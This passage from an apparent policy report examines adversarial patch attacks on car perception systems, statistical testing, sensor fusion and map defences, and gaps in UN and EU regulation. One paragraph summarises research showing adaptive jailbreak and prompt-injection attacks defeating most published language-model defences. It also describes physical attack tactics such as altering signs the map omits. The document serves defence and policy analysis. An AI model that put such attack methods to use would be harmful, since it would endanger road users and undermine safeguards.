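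**Closed-loop tests.** By the rule of three, which also applies to crash-free miles, a team needs about 300 runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Testing every combination of five speeds, four kinds of lighting and three attacks this way takes 18,000 runs. That is 300 hours in a simulator at one minute per run, which a team can spread over many computers, or 3,000 hours on a test track at ten minutes per run. Most runs therefore have to be simulated, with enough track tests to check that the simulator is realistic.

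The tests also have to include the car's other safety functions. According to *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (2025), most studies of attacks leave out safety mechanisms that cars already have, and the few that include them tend to examine a single driver-assistance function. The paper examined several mechanisms together, but only in simulation and with a driver model that followed fixed rules.

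Some countries require approval of a vehicle's cybersecurity before sale. Under the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), the manufacturer must notify the approval authority of any change that affects the vehicle's technical performance in cybersecurity. The authority may accept the change or ask for further tests. If the authority counts resistance to adversarial patches as cybersecurity, a company that retrains its detector every month could face this process each time.

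An update cycle can take much longer than the afternoon an attacker needs to change a sticker. In Waymo's construction-zone recall, 11 weeks passed between the first incident and the completed software update.

A cluster of missed detections at one sign could reveal an attack, but a car can record a miss only if a map or another car shows that the sign was there. Suppose cars miss a typical sign on one pass in 1,000, and 100 cars from the fleet pass it each day. If misses are independent, three in one day would happen by chance about once in 18 years. But a fleet that monitors 100,000 signs would get about 15 such false alarms every day. Raising the threshold to five misses would cut them to one every few months. Real misses also cluster because of weather or parked trucks, so the team would need to rule out ordinary causes before suspecting a patch.

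**The experience with language models.** Developers of language models also attack and retrain their systems continually, and their experience shows the danger of relying on stored attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against users seeking harmful answers and against malicious instructions hidden in other text. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original tests had found success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, one of three defences that relied on training with examples of attacks, let through 2% of a fixed set of attacks but 96% of the adaptive ones. In a smaller comparison, an automated search beat the defences in 69% of cases, while human attackers collectively beat them in all cases. The paper concludes that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness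 only against the kinds of attack that developers compute inside the training loop. Attackers can try many messages on a chatbot in an hour, whereas each new attempt at a physical attack on a car usually requires a new print and another drive, so new attacks on cars should appear more slowly.

### Protections outside the network

A car can also survive a perception error if another component corrects it. Comparing several sensors was the most common protection in the survey by Liao and colleagues. How much this helps depends on how the car resolves disagreements between the sensors. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss a real object 1% of the time and report a false one 0.1% of the time, independently of each other. The table shows the results when an attacker controls the camera's detections but cannot affect the LiDAR.

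| Rule for braking | Attacker hides a real object from the camera | Attacker shows the camera a false object |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | Car fails to brake 1% of the time | Car always brakes |
| Both sensors must agree | Car always fails to brake | Car brakes 0.1% of the time |

No simple rule of this kind protects against both attacks. A designer can require stronger evidence for hard braking than for slowing down, which limits the harm from a false object but delays the response to a real one.

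If a stored map lists a stop sign, the car can plan to stop there even if a patch on the sign hides it from the camera. A map that lists 99% of stop signs would defeat 99% of hiding attacks on randomly chosen signs. But an attacker who knows which signs are missing from the map can choose one of those, most likely a new or temporary sign. Maps help less against false signs, because the car cannot ignore every sign that the map lacks when some are real ones put up by road workers. Someone also has to keep the map up to date, since an outdated entry could make the car stop where a town has removed the sign.

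**Sign memory.** The memory for signs in some production cars protects against brief hiding attacks but prolongs the effect of a false sign.

A car can pull over or stop when it can no longer rely on its sensors. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the security vendor Autocrypt, describes a similar requirement in the new UN rules, under which a vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state if a person who should take over does not respond. This is useful against attacks that visibly disrupt a sensor, such as jamming a LiDAR or blurring a camera. It does not help if the detector is wrong with high confidence, because a road with a hidden stop sign looks to the software like a road without one. Stopping also helps an attacker who wants to block traffic, as with the cones on robotaxis.

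Unlike adversarial training, these protections do not depend on prior exposure to a similar pattern. They cannot replace adversarial training where the camera is the only source of information, such as for the text on a temporary sign.

### What the rules require

Neither UN Regulation 155 nor Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires manufacturers to test their cars against adaptive attackers.

Regulation 155 comes closest to requiring a retraining cycle. It makes manufacturers assess the risks to a vehicle, protect against them, test the protections before approval and monitor vehicles on the road for attacks. Manufacturers must also check whether their measures still work as new threats appear, and report to the approval authority at least once a year. Vehicles must provide data for investigating attacks, and this data could fill part of the gap in US crash reports.

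The list of risks is the weak point, because UNECE's annex of threats mainly concerns hacking, such as stolen encryption keys and malicious software updates. Two entries mention sensors. The first covers interference with sensors and short-range wireless systems, and prescribes security controls on systems with remote access. The second covers manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a sensor in the gearbox, and prescribes preventing and detecting unauthorised access. Neither remedy would help against a patch on a stop sign, because the attacker never touches the car. A separate entry on falsified driving data suggests comparing data from different sources, which is closer to what a car would need.

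The annex does not mention adversarial examples, but manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and find another remedy if a listed one is insufficient. The regulation defines a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system or a person, which is broad enough to include a sticker. An approval authority could therefore ask how a car handles adversarial patches, and refuse approval if the risk assessment left out a relevant threat.

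Even then, the test might be weak. The manufacturer has to show through "appropriate and sufficient" testing that its own security measures are effective, and the authority checks a sample of them, focusing on high risks. A manufacturer could pass by testing its defence on a fixed set of patches, although such tests have overstated the robustness of many published defences. An authority that knew this research could interpret "sufficient" as requiring an adaptive attack, but the wording does not require that interpretation.

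Under Regulation 155, the staff who approve vehicles need knowledge of automotive risk assessment. A footnote gives one example of a relevant standard, ISO/SAE 21434, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. The regulation does not mention ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles, and does not oblige manufacturers to follow either document.

**The UN rules on automated driving.** In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One version is a Global Technical Regulation, which each country can adopt through its own legal process. The other, Regulation 185, works through vehicle approvals that participating countries recognise. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gave countries six months to object to Regulation 185.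 It could take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules do not cover driver-assistance systems (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*), so they would not have applied to any of the production cars that researchers fooled with tape, stickers or projected images.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The system must detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving, but the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. Authorities may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests. Neither this summary nor the list of contents in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations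 Global Technical Regulation* (2026) mentions tests by adaptive attackers.

A meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes rules that rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. This helps when assessing resistance to adversarial attacks, because manufacturers could train their networks to pass any fixed test. However, a safety case may omit attacks unless someone at the authority asks about them.

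Officials are still working out which security problems companies must report. A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have companies report any cybersecurity threat identified to a safety-relevant control unit (one of the car's onboard computers), not just a "compromised" unit. Companies would have to report a threat before it had done any damage. It is unclear whether a sticker that misleads an otherwise intact computer would count.

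In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and Sidley expects the country will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. The UN rules may still influence American regulators and companies that want to sell cars abroad.

Unlike Regulation 155, the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples. Article 15, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, requires high-risk AI systems to include measures to prevent, detect and respond to them "where appropriate", but leaves the choice of measures open. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* adds that technical solutions should suit the system's risks and context.

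Under the article, the Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. A benchmark of fixed attacks would have the same weakness as a stored set of patches. The article's requirements have not yet taken effect. They start in August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I of the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* describes the amendment that set this date, which came into force on 27 July 2026.

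Even that date may not matter much for cars. Annex I divides the EU's product laws into two sections. The requirements for high-risk AI apply alongside the laws in Section A, according to the Council of the EU's text of the 2026 amendments. Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products under Section B, and Article 15 is not among them (Article 2, in the copy published by the Emerging Technology Observatory). When the EU passed the Act in 2024, Section B included its approval laws for motor vehicles. Under the provisions that do apply, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes further rules under those laws. A duty to protect cars against adversarial examples would therefore have to come from future vehicle legislation.
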